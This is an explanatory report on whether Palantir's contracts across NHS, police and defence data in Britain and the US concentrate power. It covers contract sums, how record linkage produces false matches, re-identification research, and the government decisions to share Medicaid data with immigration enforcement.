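# One AI vendor across health, police and defence data as a concentration-of-power risk

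## What it means for one vendor to work across a state's data

Governments keep records about people in many separate places. A hospital holds diagnoses and appointments, a police force holds arrests and intelligence reports, and an immigration service holds visa files. Different offices bought the systems that store these records at different times, and many cannot exchange data. A data integration platform is software that connects such databases, puts their contents into one format and lets users search, analyse and act on them together. The vendor is the private company that supplies and maintains the platform under contract.

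Palantir Technologies, an American company that Peter Thiel, Alex Karp and others founded in 2003, sells platforms of this kind to health services, police forces, immigration agencies and armed forces. The CIA's venture capital arm was an early investor, and the first customers came from intelligence and the military. Critics in Britain and the United States fear that one company's presence in so many parts of government creates powers that no ministry intended. Whether that fear is justified depends on what the software does, who controls the data in it and how much the contracts cover.

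### One hospital as an example

Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's business in Britain and Europe, described a typical use of its platform to MPs in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). One hospital system records which patient is due in which operating theatre, and another holds the staff roster. A manager who wants to fill a free slot needs both. The platform takes extracts from each system, cleans them and maps them onto an ontology, which is a model of things such as patients, nurses and theatres and how they relate. The NHS, Britain's public health service, calls its shared version a canonical data model and aims to use the same one across the country. The manager sees patients, theatres and staff side by side and picks a patient, and the platform writes the choice back into the original system. Writing back is often the hard part. Many older systems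 can't accept it, so someone has to type the decision in by hand, and much of the gain in efficiency is lost.

The hospital trust, the public body that runs the hospital, is the data controller, which means it decides why and how to use personal data. Palantir is a data processor, which means it handles the data on the trust's instructions. Each trust has its own instance, a separate copy of the platform with its own data and access rules, so staff elsewhere cannot see anything in it unless the trust gives them access.

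Purpose limitation is the legal principle that an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not freely use them for another. The trust collected the patient's details to treat the patient, and scheduling the operation fits that purpose. Medical research is a different purpose and needs its own justification, and immigration enforcement is even further from treatment. Palantir's software has a corresponding feature that makes access depend on a person's role and a purpose. The controller can also put the data for one purpose into a container that only the people working on it can open. In July 2025 Mosley knew of no access for research. He also stressed several times that the controller chooses the purposes. The software enforces those choices, so the protection depends on what the controller chooses and on the law behind it.

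Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat MP who has spent 40 years designing such systems, found a gap in this account. Much of the platform's value comes from combining data from several hospitals, and the combined data no longer have one obvious controller. Mosley replied that the same access rules apply to the data at every later step. His reply covers who can open a file, but not which body decides what the combined file is for.

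### How Palantir differs from its neighbours in the industry

Palantir licenses software, unlike a data broker, which gathers information about people and sells it. By Mosley's account, the customer owns both the data and the code that transforms them. Medact, a health workers' charity that wants the NHS to drop Palantir, also says in its briefing *Concerns Regarding Palantir Technologies in NHS Data Systems* (2026) that selling data is not the company's business model.

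Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that Palantir's business is to organise the data a customer already holds and then apply AI to them. This differs from the business of a cloud host, which rents out storage and computing power. Amazon hosts the NHS platform's data in its London data centres, while Palantir supplies the software that organises the stored tables into records of patients and operating theatres. Palantir's business also differs from that of AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train general-purpose models.

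On the available evidence, Palantir does not hold data on British patients, suspects and soldiers in a single database. The NHS instances of its software run in a public cloud, while the armed forces' instances for material classified secret or above run on networks with no connection to the internet. Most of this evidence comes from Palantir itself, though the company gave it to a parliamentary committee.

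### The size and spread of the contracts

British public bodies have spent or agreed to spend just over £992m with Palantir since 2014, according to *Revealed* (Colbert, 2026), an investigation for the news site the Nerve based on freedom of information replies, departmental spending records and reported contracts. About £372m of that was still unpaid as of October 2026. This consists of £240.6m for a deal that the Ministry of Defence awarded in December 2025 and £131.6m for the Federated Data Platform (FDP), which has linked NHS data in England since 2024. The FDP could cost up to £330m, of which the NHS spent £198.4m in the first two years. The £992m total assumes that both contracts run to their full value.

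The health minister James Frith has since told MPs that the FDP contract will end in 2029 and that a new tender will begin in late 2027 (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*). The NHS may therefore never reach the £330m ceiling. The £992m total is best read as a maximum for the contracts journalists know about, and any they have not found would raise it.

Colbert's colleagues at the Nerve had published a lower total of at least £670m in January 2026. Cadwalladr, Young and Colbert (2026), in *Revealed*, found at least 34 current and past contracts across ten or more departments, as well as local councils and police authorities. The table combines their breakdown with the October additions. Some rows cover deals and others cover actual spending, so they do not add up to the total.

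| Part of the state | Known Palantir contracts or spending | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | £388m in current and past deals; £196m spent from April 2021 to 2026 | Cadwalladr and colleagues; Colbert |
| Nuclear weapons agency | £15m for "cloud support" | Cadwalladr and colleagues |
| NHS | more than £244m in 12 contracts and extensions by January 2026 | Cadwalladr and colleagues |
| Police | £7.8m on software | Colbert |
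| Smaller or newer customers | Environment department, Homes for Ukraine scheme, Coventry city council; more recently the Home Office, the Financial Conduct Authority and the National Energy System Operator | Cadwalladr and colleagues; Colbert |

Defence and health made up about 94% of the January total, and policing made up less than 1% of the October total. But spending is a poor guide to how sensitive the data is, because a police force can put intelligence on thousands of people into a system that costs less than a hospital scanner.

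Most of the growth is recent. An earlier count by the news site Byline Times, which the campaign group CAAT cites, came to £244.5m for 2014 to 2023, though the two counts may not cover quite the same things. Outsiders also have trouble checking these sums. The Procurement Act 2023 gives departments 90 days to publish a contract or state publicly why they are withholding it. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) found that the Ministry of Defence did neither for that deal. The ministry blamed an administrative error. It would neither confirm nor deny the nuclear agency's contracts, which are missing from the government's public contract finder.

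Novara Media's *What Is Palantir?* lists the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Department of Defense among the company's American customers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, is also a customer. The US Army has combined its many Palantir purchases under one enterprise agreement. *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) reports that Palantir took in $2.31bn worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, when its sales to American companies overtook its sales to the American government for the first time.

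### Why Microsoft raises fewer of these questions

Microsoft would be a better example than Palantir if size were the only problem. A minister's written answer to Parliament, *Government Departments* (Gould, 2025), put public spending on Microsoft software licences at about £1.9bn in the 2024/25 financial year, nearly twice the twelve-year total for Palantir.

Microsoft also leads among contracts that mention AI, largely because of one contract worth about £1bn for a supercomputer for the Met Office, the national weather service. Piggott (2026), in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*, counts £1.03bn for Microsoft and £670m for Palantir between January 2018 and October 2026. (The second figure equals the Nerve's January total but comes from a separate count.) Without the supercomputer contract, Palantir leads with more than twice the value of the next company, the consultancy KPMG. The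 gap between Microsoft and Palantir has also narrowed quickly. Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Lines*, put Microsoft's total at nearly three times Palantir's, and the ratio is now about one and a half. The tracker finds contracts by keyword, so all these figures depend on how buyers described what they bought.

Former Palantir employees compare the company to Microsoft, arguing that few people worry that Bill Gates will steal their spreadsheets. Wilding reports this argument in *The state of Palantir* but objects that Palantir places its own engineers inside client organisations to find problems and build solutions, which Microsoft does not usually do for Excel users. The objection has some force, but may have less each year. Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that consultancies such as Accenture and PwC now do most of the on-site work in hospitals,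 and that NHS analysts run many parts of the data model without Palantir.

An integration platform contains a model of who people are and how they are connected, whereas word processors and storage services handle files without interpreting their contents. This difference would remain even if the vendor withdrew all its engineers. Officials act on the platform's results when they decide, for example, which patient gets an operating slot or which suspect to visit. Combining records can also reveal facts that none of the original databases contained. Whoever designs the model, or can change it without the customer noticing, therefore has an influence on decisions that a supplier of disk space lacks.

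The contrast is one of degree, since Microsoft also sells analysis. In 2026 the UK Defence Journal reported that the Ministry of Defence had a two-year, £13.3m contract for access to Microsoft's Threat Analysis Centre. One popular objection to Palantir also applies to its larger rivals. Marietje Schaake, a technology policy specialist at Stanford University, told Cadwalladr and colleagues that American law lets the authorities access data that a US company holds anywhere in the world. If she is right, the NHS has that problem with Amazon whether or not it keeps Palantir.

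### Three claims that need separate evidence

Public argument about Palantir often treats three claims as one. The first is that the state gains a joined view of people, with officials able to see someone's health, police and immigration records together. Medact fears this for NHS patients. It points out that users can drag and drop data between Foundry, the product underneath the FDP, and Gotham, the product Palantir developed for defence and intelligence. Mosley confirmed that the two work together and that military customers use both. Compatibility makes a link between the NHS and, say, the Home Office cheaper to build, but it is not evidence that anyone has built one. A joined view also doesn't require a powerful vendor. A government could write the software itself, or split the work among a dozen small suppliers, and its officials could see just as much. The American dispute over immigration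 officers' use of records from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is fundamentally about what one agency may do with another's data.

The second claim is that the vendor gains leverage over the state and can obtain better terms or influence decisions because its customers cannot easily do without it. This could be true even if no record ever left the instance it started in, because the NHS, the army and the police would each still depend on the same company. Mosley denied any technical lock-in, but he conceded that a service which delivers important results "arguably" creates a form of dependency, and he recommended managing it through the terms of the contract. Frith has gone further and spoken of ending the NHS's "over-dependence" on one supplier, as quoted in Good Law Project's *WIN* (2026). Leverage is also an old complaint about ordinary software.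 One person whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed about slow updates to AI products described councils as "at the mercy of vendors to an extent".

The third claim is that a small group could use the joined view or the leverage to gain or keep power. Concentration of power means a shift of control over the state or society to a few people or organisations whom others can no longer effectively check. For that to happen, someone must want it, and courts, parliaments and civil servants must fail to stop it. A state could have joined records and a dominant supplier for decades while elections went on as before. A faction that controlled one security service could also use that service's files against its opponents without hospital data or a contractor.

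Critics often support this last claim with the politics of Palantir's founders, above all Thiel's 2009 statement that he no longer believed freedom and democracy to be compatible. That statement is evidence of one man's views, but little evidence of what he could do through a software licence. The company's own conduct is more instructive, though mixed. Mosley assured MPs that Palantir does not pick and choose among the policies of elected governments. Wilding recounts that three months later Mosley said the company would not bid for work on the government's digital identity scheme, because the scheme had not been in the governing party's manifesto. Choosing among policies gives a vendor a say that voters never gave it, but a vendor that serves every elected government will not restrain one that abuses its data. Any company can decline to bid, however, and doing so is a much smaller step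 than withdrawing a system that a ministry already depends on.

### Decisions that nobody made together

Officials made these decisions separately, and perhaps no single ministry intended the combined result. The NHS wanted shorter waiting lists. The Ministry of Defence (2025) wanted continued licences and support for data analytics that inform strategic, tactical and live operational decisions, compatible with NATO allies' Palantir systems. Bedfordshire Police wanted to combine criminal records with other intelligence. Each could defend its own purchase, but none was responsible for considering what follows when the others choose the same company. In her answer about Microsoft, Gould gave the general rule that departments and public bodies are responsible for their own procurement, and said that the Cabinet Office holds no full central record.

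The government does have a system for looking at a supplier as a whole. The Cabinet Office keeps a list of strategic suppliers, 36 of them in July 2026, and assigns each a Crown Representative, an official who oversees its dealings with the state. Palantir is not on the list. The Cabinet Office publishes no criteria, but outside analysts assume a threshold of about £100m a year, and Colbert notes that the FDP alone brought in £198.4m in two years. Defence spending takes Palantir well above the assumed threshold. The Cabinet Office nevertheless told Wrigley in March 2026 that it had no plans to add the company.

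The breadth was at least partly intended. Karp wrote to shareholders in 2022 that Palantir was working towards a future in which all large institutions in the United States and allied countries run significant parts of their operations on its software. British ministers announced a "strategic partnership" between the company and the Ministry of Defence in September 2025. Karp described a sales ambition that many software companies share, which falls well short of a plan to join up the records of the people in those systems. The separate purchases add up to more than a long customer list only if records move between one customer's instance and another's, or if the company can use its position with one ministry when it bargains with the next.

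## How separate records are joined into one picture of a person

A police force may hold information about the same person in dozens of systems. Since 2023 Bedfordshire Police has worked with Palantir on a pilot called Nectar to join such records. Nectar runs on Foundry, the product that also underlies the FDP. Wilding and Milmo, in *UK police working with controversial tech giant Palantir on real-time surveillance network*, quote documents that describe the aim as "a single, unified view" of data from nine forces at first and eventually from the whole country.

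The force had good reasons to want this. Under a scheme called Clare's Law, police can tell people about a partner's or former partner's history of violence. Bedfordshire Police (2026) had to respond to a coroner about a woman who had applied under the scheme before she died. The coroner was concerned that all the relevant agencies "worked in silo". A Clare's Law check depends on finding every relevant record, and a missed one can leave someone in danger, although better software would not make agencies cooperate.

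Nectar draws on much more than criminal records. An internal memo lists 11 types of special category data (information the law protects more strictly), such as health, race, religion, political opinions and sex life. The platform combines crime records with other intelligence, including financial information, and covers victims, witnesses and children as well as suspects. The documents also mention profiles of people "about to commit a criminal offence", though Palantir denies that anyone uses the software to predict crime. The force said in 2025 that it was not yet using Nectar for criminal investigations, only for limited tasks such as Clare's Law checks (Wilding, Clugston and Milmo, *Rape victims could have health data and sexual history trawled by police*).

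### Connecting, cleaning and mapping

The first step is to build connectors, software that reads a source system and copies selected data from it. The platform then works on these copies, so a heavy search does not slow down the system that officers use to log crimes. If someone corrects or deletes a record at the source, the copy on the platform stays unchanged until the next update. David Davis, a former shadow home secretary, listed data deletion among his concerns about Nectar.

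A single connector can bring in records about a great many people. One of Nectar's sources is Athena, a records system that nine forces share. *Palantir* (Colbert and Chowdhury, 2026) quotes an impact assessment stating that data from platforms like Athena will "populate content" in Nectar's applications. Bedfordshire's software may therefore hold records that officers in Kent or West Mercia created. According to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK*, Athena held more than 1,000 records in 2025 on people who had not been charged with a crime.

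The next step is to clean the records. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes this step for Splink, free software that the ministry wrote to link court, prison and probation records. Splink's users put names into capitals, standardise punctuation, remove invalid postcodes and write every date of birth in the same order. Cleaning can also change an organisation's figures. Matt Hennessy, chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, explained in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Federated Data Platform* (2026) that cleaning a waiting list removes "ghost patients", who have died, have already had treatment or no longer need it. The list gets shorter, but the remaining patients do not necessarily see a doctor sooner. Hennessy agreed that a hospital can do this without the FDP.

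The third step is to map the cleaned data onto the ontology. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the committee that the NHS's canonical data model specifies how to represent "very tedious things" such as dates, as well as many medical terms. A police ontology might contain people, phones, addresses and incidents, with relationships such as "lives at" or "called".

These definitions affect what officers later see. If the ontology records only that two people are "associated", a victim who phoned her attacker looks much like an accomplice who phoned him. Davis worried about this kind of error, in which a system for plotting criminal networks flags people who have done nothing wrong. A more detailed model can distinguish the two cases if the source systems recorded the difference.

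### Deciding which records describe the same person

A map of the data does not show whether the John Smith in a custody record is the John Smith in a probation file. Linking records is easy when both systems use the same reliable identity number. Without one, software has to compare names, dates of birth and addresses, any of which may contain errors. Splink uses the method that Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, which Smith and Elliot call the classical approach in *Improving record linkage via Occam's razor*. Nectar may use another method, but any method must balance false links against missed ones.

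The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* sets out the calculation. For each field, m is the chance that two records agree if they belong to the same person. It falls below 1 because people move house, change their names and make typing errors. The chance that records of two different people agree by coincidence is u. An agreeing field adds log₂(m/u) to the evidence for a match. A disagreeing field adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. The starting point depends on λ, the chance that two records picked at random belong to the same person:

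W = log₂(λ/(1 − λ)) + the sum of the field weights

probability of a match = 2^W / (1 + 2^W)

Suppose two files each cover the same million people. Pairing every record in one file with every record in the other gives a trillion pairs, of which a million are true matches. The share of pairs that match, λ, is one in a million, which gives a starting weight of −19.93. Suppose surnames agree in 95% of true matches (m = 0.95) and 0.1% of other pairs (u = 0.001), and dates of birth agree in 97% of true matches (m = 0.97) and 0.004% of other pairs (u = 0.00004). Agreement on surname then adds 9.89 and agreement on date of birth adds 14.57. This brings the total to 4.53, or about a 96% probability that the two records belong to the same person.

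Counting pairs gives the same answer. Of the million true pairs, 921,500 (0.95 × 0.97 × 1 million) agree on both surname and date of birth. Of the trillion false pairs, 40,000 (0.001 × 0.00004 × 1 trillion) also agree on both. Two particular strangers have only a one in 25 million chance of matching this way, but a trillion comparisons produce enough coincidences to attach a stranger's record to about one person in 25.

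An address helps a lot in matching records. Suppose it agrees for 80% of true pairs and each person shares a home with two others in the file, so u, the chance that records of two different people agree on address, is 0.000002. The pairs then fall into groups by which fields agree.

| Fields that agree | True pairs | False pairs | Probability of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surname, date of birth and address | 737,200 | fewer than 1 | almost 100% |
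| Date of birth and address only | 38,800 | 80 | 99.8% |
| Surname and address only | 22,800 | 2,000 | 92% |
| Surname and date of birth only | 184,300 | 40,000 | 82% |

If the software accepts every pair with a probability of at least 95%, comparing addresses as well cuts the false links from 40,000 to about 80. It also cuts the true links from 921,500 to 776,000, mainly because the records of people who have moved no longer reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold to 80% would restore those links, along with the 40,000 false ones. Either threshold might do for a statistical study of how long court cases take. But in a Clare's Law check, a missed link can leave a woman without a warning, and a false one can attribute another man's violence to her partner.

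The table also overstates the probability of a match, because the formula assumes that fields agree or disagree independently, which is often untrue within families. If one of the two people who share your home also has your surname, the third row contains about a million false pairs instead of 2,000, and the probability of a match drops from 92% to about 2%. The records of twins who live together agree on all three fields. First names help to separate relatives, so a careful designer would include them.

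Strong agreement on some fields can also outweigh disagreement on others. In one of the Ministry of Justice's examples, the date of birth and the city count against a match, but the names and email address raise the probability to 99.9%. This is sensible when a clerk has mistyped a date of birth.

### What a false link does to someone

Splink already helps court staff find the probation records of people who come before a court, as part of preparing cases for sentencing. In a pilot in Essex, it finds the police identity numbers of people on probation, and staff send those numbers to the police each day to learn of any arrests. A false link could put a stranger's history into the sentencing papers, or lead a probation officer to think that someone they supervise had been arrested when it was another person.

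Splink also groups linked records into clusters, each meant to describe one person, so one wrong link between two clusters can merge two people's entire histories. The magistrates' court system alone contains 19.6 million records, including duplicates, so even a low error rate could affect many people.

The Ministry of Justice acknowledges that linkage produces errors and may work less well for some groups, such as those whose records contain more typing mistakes. Staff can record manual corrections so that errors do not return. They cannot measure accuracy exactly, because even a human checker may not be able to tell whether two records describe the same person. The ministry has no complaints procedure specific to Splink, on the grounds that the software does not itself make decisions about people. Someone whose file contains a stranger's record must first discover the mistake and then complain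 to the court or prison service.

The ministry built Splink in-house after finding that existing free packages could not handle tens or hundreds of millions of records. It therefore does not depend on Palantir for its joined view of people across courts, prisons and probation. Joining records can create false links, whoever supplies the software.

### From a search to a new record

Once the records are linked, a search for one person can return everything in the cluster. Trevor Rodenhurst, Bedfordshire's chief constable, said in The Spectator's *Meet Britain's new RoboCops* (2025) that as soon as the force switched on the Clare's Law tool, it identified 70 people whom officers needed to contact. By July 2026 Nectar also had applications for phone data. Computer Weekly describes Project Retrace, which maps the places a person has visited, and another application that analyses and translates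 a phone's contents.

Palantir told Wilding and Milmo that, within eight days of going live, the software had helped the force find over 120 young people in danger of abuse or exploitation. It later told Wilding and colleagues that the software had cut the time for Clare's Law checks by 85% and made them more accurate. The force says that domestic violence disclosures have trebled. These figures come from the supplier and its customer, and they measure speed and volume, not how many alerts named the wrong person or how many people suffered less harm.

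Amin and Gelder (2026) reported in September that five East Midlands police forces would stop using Nectar, out of 12 that had been using it.

The last step adds users' decisions to the data. Mosley told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that each decision generates new data, which the platform captures alongside the old. This helps the next officer, who can see that a colleague has already warned someone. But suppose an officer flags a man as dangerous because a false link ties him to a stranger's conviction. The next search finds both the conviction and the flag, which look like separate pieces of evidence although the conviction led to the flag. Removing the link does not remove the flag unless someone traces the flag back to the link. Mosley says the software keeps an audit trail, which would help an investigator who already suspected a mistake.

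### Why combined records reveal more than separate ones

Palantir usually answers critics of Nectar by saying that the software acquires no data the customer does not already hold and "simply organises" what is there. This may well be true of the records themselves, but it leaves out what people can learn by combining them.

Pseudonymisation replaces names and identity numbers with codes that whoever holds the key can reverse. The remaining details may still single someone out. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) recounts Latanya Sweeney's finding that zip code, date of birth and gender were enough to identify 87% of Americans uniquely.

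The figure is so high because there are far more combinations of birth date and sex than people in a zip code with 10,000 residents. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes make about 58,000 combinations. If birth dates were spread evenly, about 84% of residents would share their combination with nobody else. Places and times narrow the possibilities even faster. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each a place and time, were enough to single out 95% of people in a set of mobile phone records. Project Retrace works with the same kind of information, although police usually know whose phone they have.

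Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) estimated in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset, even one that covers only a sample of the population. Organisations that release pseudonymised data sometimes defend the practice by saying that they release only a sample, so a record that seems to match one person could belong to someone else with the same attributes. Rocher and colleagues tested this defence with a statistical model that estimates how likely a match is to be correct even when most of the population is missing. The 99.98% figure is an estimate from that model, not a count of people actually re-identified. In tests on 210 populations, the model distinguished unique people from others well, scoring between 0.84 and 0.97 on a scale where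 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

To name a person whose record is unique in a dataset, however, an attacker also needs a second source that contains both the name and the same attributes, and the overlap may be weak. *Re-identification of individuals in genomic datasets using public face images* tested whether photographs of faces could be matched to genomes. The top guess had a relatively low success rate even when the researchers used people's actual physical traits instead of predicting them from the pictures.

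A pseudonymised hospital file is fairly safe with a researcher who has nothing to compare it with. A data integration platform can supply something an outside attacker lacks, such as a named file containing the same postcodes, birth dates and appointment times. If the same user could search both files, removing names from the health records would give patients little protection.

Combining records can also expose facts about organisations. Young and Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It beggars belief’*, quote a hypothetical example from an anonymous engineer working with the Ministry of Defence. A parcel label carries a part number, a delivery address on the island of Diego Garcia and an arrival date of 4 April. None of these details is secret, but someone who knows that the part fits a nuclear submarine can work out where the submarine will be and when. Specialists in official secrecy disagree about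 whether a collection of unclassified items should itself be classified.

The example makes a convincing case that such an inference is possible, but it is not evidence that Palantir has made one. A second anonymous source told Young and Cadwalladr that the company "probably" has a complete profile of the whole British population. That would require Palantir's own staff to see and combine data from many customers, which neither source demonstrated. Palantir called the claims "entirely false". Luke Pollard, a defence minister, had told Parliament in January that the ministry keeps ownership of its data and has contractual controls. Ownership would not prevent the kind of inference the engineer described, since anyone who can read the three details can make it. The controls matter more because they can limit who reads all three.

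### What language models add

The Fellegi–Sunter method compares fields such as surname and postcode, but much of the information hospitals and police forces hold is in free text, such as clinic letters, witness statements, officers' notes and messages from seized phones. Until recently, someone had to read these or search for exact words. Large language models can extract facts from such text, translate it and search it by meaning. Rodenhurst told The Spectator that one of the force's mobile laboratories had quickly found a gang's Romanian messages about buying guns and drugs, and translated them.

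A complicated search across several databases used to need an analyst who knew how each one worked. Bedfordshire police officers can now type a question in ordinary English and get an answer drawn from dozens of systems. This saves time, but it also means that analysts' working hours no longer limit how many people a force can look into.

Lermen and colleagues gave AI agents descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with names, links and other direct identifiers removed, and let the agents search the web to identify them. The agents correctly identified 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. In most of the remaining cases they gave no answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while a human investigator might have needed hours.

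In a second experiment, closer to record linkage, the researchers tried to match Hacker News accounts to a large pool of LinkedIn profiles. A language model extracted clues from the text, such as a person's job, interests and writing style. The software then searched for profiles with a similar meaning, and a model compared the best candidates and rated its confidence in the match. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of proposed matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the true pairs. An older method, adapted from the one Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%. Search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from comparing candidates.

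The results probably overstate the danger to the average forum user. The people in both experiments had openly linked their accounts to LinkedIn before the researchers removed the links, so they may have taken little care to stay anonymous. On a harder task, matching users across film discussions on Reddit, the same approach found only 2.8% of pairs at 99% precision. None of these experiments used medical or police records, which often describe a person's life in more detail than a forum account does, so it would be unwise to assume they are harder to match.

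Language models can also state errors fluently. In the first experiment, about one in ten of the names that the agents gave was wrong. Anyone can convert a match weight of 4.53 into a 4% chance of error, but a paragraph that begins "He has two previous convictions for assault" includes no such number unless the designers add one. Models also sometimes invent facts, which the force's press officer did not know when The Spectator's reporter asked about it.

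The police rely on human checking to catch these mistakes. Diane Coulson, an assistant chief constable in the East Midlands, promised in a statement published by ROCU, the network of regional organised crime units, that there would be "a real person always in the decision-making loop". Rodenhurst said officers must review all the case files themselves before they act. An officer who does this will notice a conviction the model made up, because no file supports it, but thorough reading uses up some of the time the software saved. False links are harder to catch, because the officer opens the file and finds a real conviction, with a matching surname and date of birth, that belongs to somebody else.

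## Whether data stays inside the agency that collected it

In response to fears that the state will link data across agencies, Palantir points out that its customers have separate instances and that each data controller sets its own access rules. It also points to the audit trail, which would show, for example, that a nurse had looked up a neighbour.

The law also restricts data sharing. Two British public bodies need a legal basis, and normally a written agreement, to combine personal records. A processor that starts using the records for its own purposes becomes liable as a controller too. Palantir also has a commercial reason not to pass on data, since an army is unlikely to renew its contract with a supplier it has caught doing so.

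This protects well against a nosy employee or a supplier that oversteps its instructions. It protects much less when the controller agrees to share the records or a government orders it to, because the software then carries out the decision and logs it correctly. Records could also leave if the vendor's staff misuse their access, a foreign government compels the vendor to hand them over, or somebody copies a file by mistake. Public evidence on these routes is very uneven.

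### Vendor staff and named patients

Palantir does not deny that its employees sometimes see customers' data. In a statement to the American public broadcaster NPR, quoted in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, the company said that employees who receive access to a dataset use it "solely to help integrate and analyze that data" and do not store it or use it for Palantir's own purposes.

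In the NHS, the dispute is about records that still carry patients' names. Much of the national analysis on the FDP uses pseudonymised data, and NHS England hired a separate company, IQVIA, to supply the pseudonymisation software. But the records arrive with names and NHS numbers attached, and someone has to load and check them and repair faulty feeds before they can be pseudonymised. Critics object to giving Palantir's engineers access at this earlier stage. NHS England says that outside staff need security clearance and a senior official's approval, and that it audits their access.

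There is no public evidence that a Palantir engineer has misused patients' records. But the critics have a point that pseudonymisation protects patients only from the analysts who receive the coded data, not from the people who handle the records before coding. NHS England could narrow the disagreement by publishing how many outside staff can see identifiable records, for how long, and what its audits have found.

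One of the Nerve's anonymous defence sources makes a much bigger allegation, that Palantir probably has a profile of the whole British population. This remains unproven, and Palantir denies it. Someone would have to physically carry data out of the Ministry of Defence's most secret networks, because they are offline. The warning that someone could work out a submarine's movements from unclassified details is more plausible, but it applies equally to any contractor with the same access.

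### Demands from a foreign government

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers of communications and remote computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" when they receive a valid order, even if they store the data abroad. Marietje Schaake's warning that American law reaches data anywhere in the world is therefore broadly right about companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

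How far it applies to Palantir depends largely on what counts as "control". If Palantir's engineers can log in to an instance that runs on Amazon's servers in London, an American court might decide that the company controls the data there. But Palantir may have nothing to hand over if an army runs the software on its own disconnected machines. Encryption offers limited protection because a platform has to decrypt records before it can search and compare them. Even if a customer keeps the keys to its stored files, whoever administers the running system may be able to read them.

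The Swiss army looked into this problem as a possible customer of Palantir. In December 2025 the Swiss magazine Republik, working with the research collective WAV, reported that army staff had concluded in an internal assessment that the American authorities might gain access to Swiss military data through the company. Palantir denies that its software exposes customers' data in this way. It later took Republik to court to make the magazine print its reply.

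The army never bought the software, so its staff were assessing the risk of a transfer rather than investigating one that had happened. Their view still deserves some weight because they had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and nobody disputes the main fact behind it, that Palantir is subject to American law.

Microsoft, a rival, has been more candid. Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American authorities without France's consent, though he said this had not happened.

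No American authority is publicly known to have used these powers to obtain a British or Swiss customer's data from Palantir. That is only mildly reassuring, because American courts can forbid a provider from telling its customer about an order.

### When a government orders its agencies to share

There is far more evidence of governments deciding that one agency should give its records to another. Britain did this with NHS data, without Palantir's involvement. From January 2017, an agreement let NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's central data systems, give the Home Office patients' last known addresses so that it could trace people suspected of immigration offences. Ministers suspended most of the arrangement in May 2018, after doctors and MPs objected that it would frighten patients away from treatment. A future government could make a similar agreement or ask Parliament for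 the power to impose one, and the FDP's access controls would not prevent either.

In the United States, sharing between agencies became general policy on 20 March 2025, when President Trump signed the executive order *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*. Trump told agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to remove obstacles to sharing them with other agencies, as far as the law allows. He also told them to seek "unfettered access" to data from state programmes, including Medicaid, that receive federal money.

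The order's stated aim was to find waste and fraud, but immigration enforcement soon became one of the main uses of shared records. In April 2025 the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, agreed on how ICE could request addresses from the Internal Revenue Service, the tax authority. ICE requested addresses for roughly 1.28 million people and received about 47,000 that August. In November 2025 Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the policy because it probably broke the law that keeps tax returns confidential. Litigation has continued in more than one court.

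EFF, an American digital rights group, argues that agencies need information to provide services or collect taxes, and that the danger begins when the government pools it and uses it for unrelated purposes. The Medicaid case is the best test of that argument because court filings have exposed almost every step.

### How Medicaid addresses became available to ICE

People who apply for Medicaid give their address and immigration status so that officials can check whether they qualify. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), oversees the programme and receives patient data from the states. CMS had long refused to share these data with ICE for immigration enforcement, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), and ICE had had a policy of not using them for that purpose since at least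 2013. In June 2025 CMS began sharing the data with ICE.

The states that later sued say this first transfer was secret. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, the two sides formalised the arrangement on 9 July 2025, after objections inside the agencies. The states allege that the agreement gave ICE direct access to two CMS databases with records on more than 78 million people. That number measures the size of the databases, not how many records ICE took.

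Medicaid officials and health care providers gave the court evidence that immigrants were already leaving the programme and using less emergency and preventive care, and that hospitals were treating people who could no longer pay.

On 12 August 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria issued a preliminary injunction that stopped ICE from using the suing states' data while the case continued. He faulted the agencies for abandoning a long-standing policy, on which states and patients had relied, without a proper decision-making process. But he saw nothing inherently unlawful in DHS obtaining such data from other agencies, and noted that several statutes seemed to permit or even require it. His order allowed the agencies to try again.

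The agencies published their reasons in November. On 29 December 2025, Chhabria ruled for the government on sharing basic details, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). An existing statute requires any agency to give DHS, on request, information in its records about the "identity and location of aliens". Chhabria also found that federal privacy and health records law allowed disclosure for law enforcement. He called the agencies' documents "hardly masterpieces" but found that they met the lenient standard that applies.

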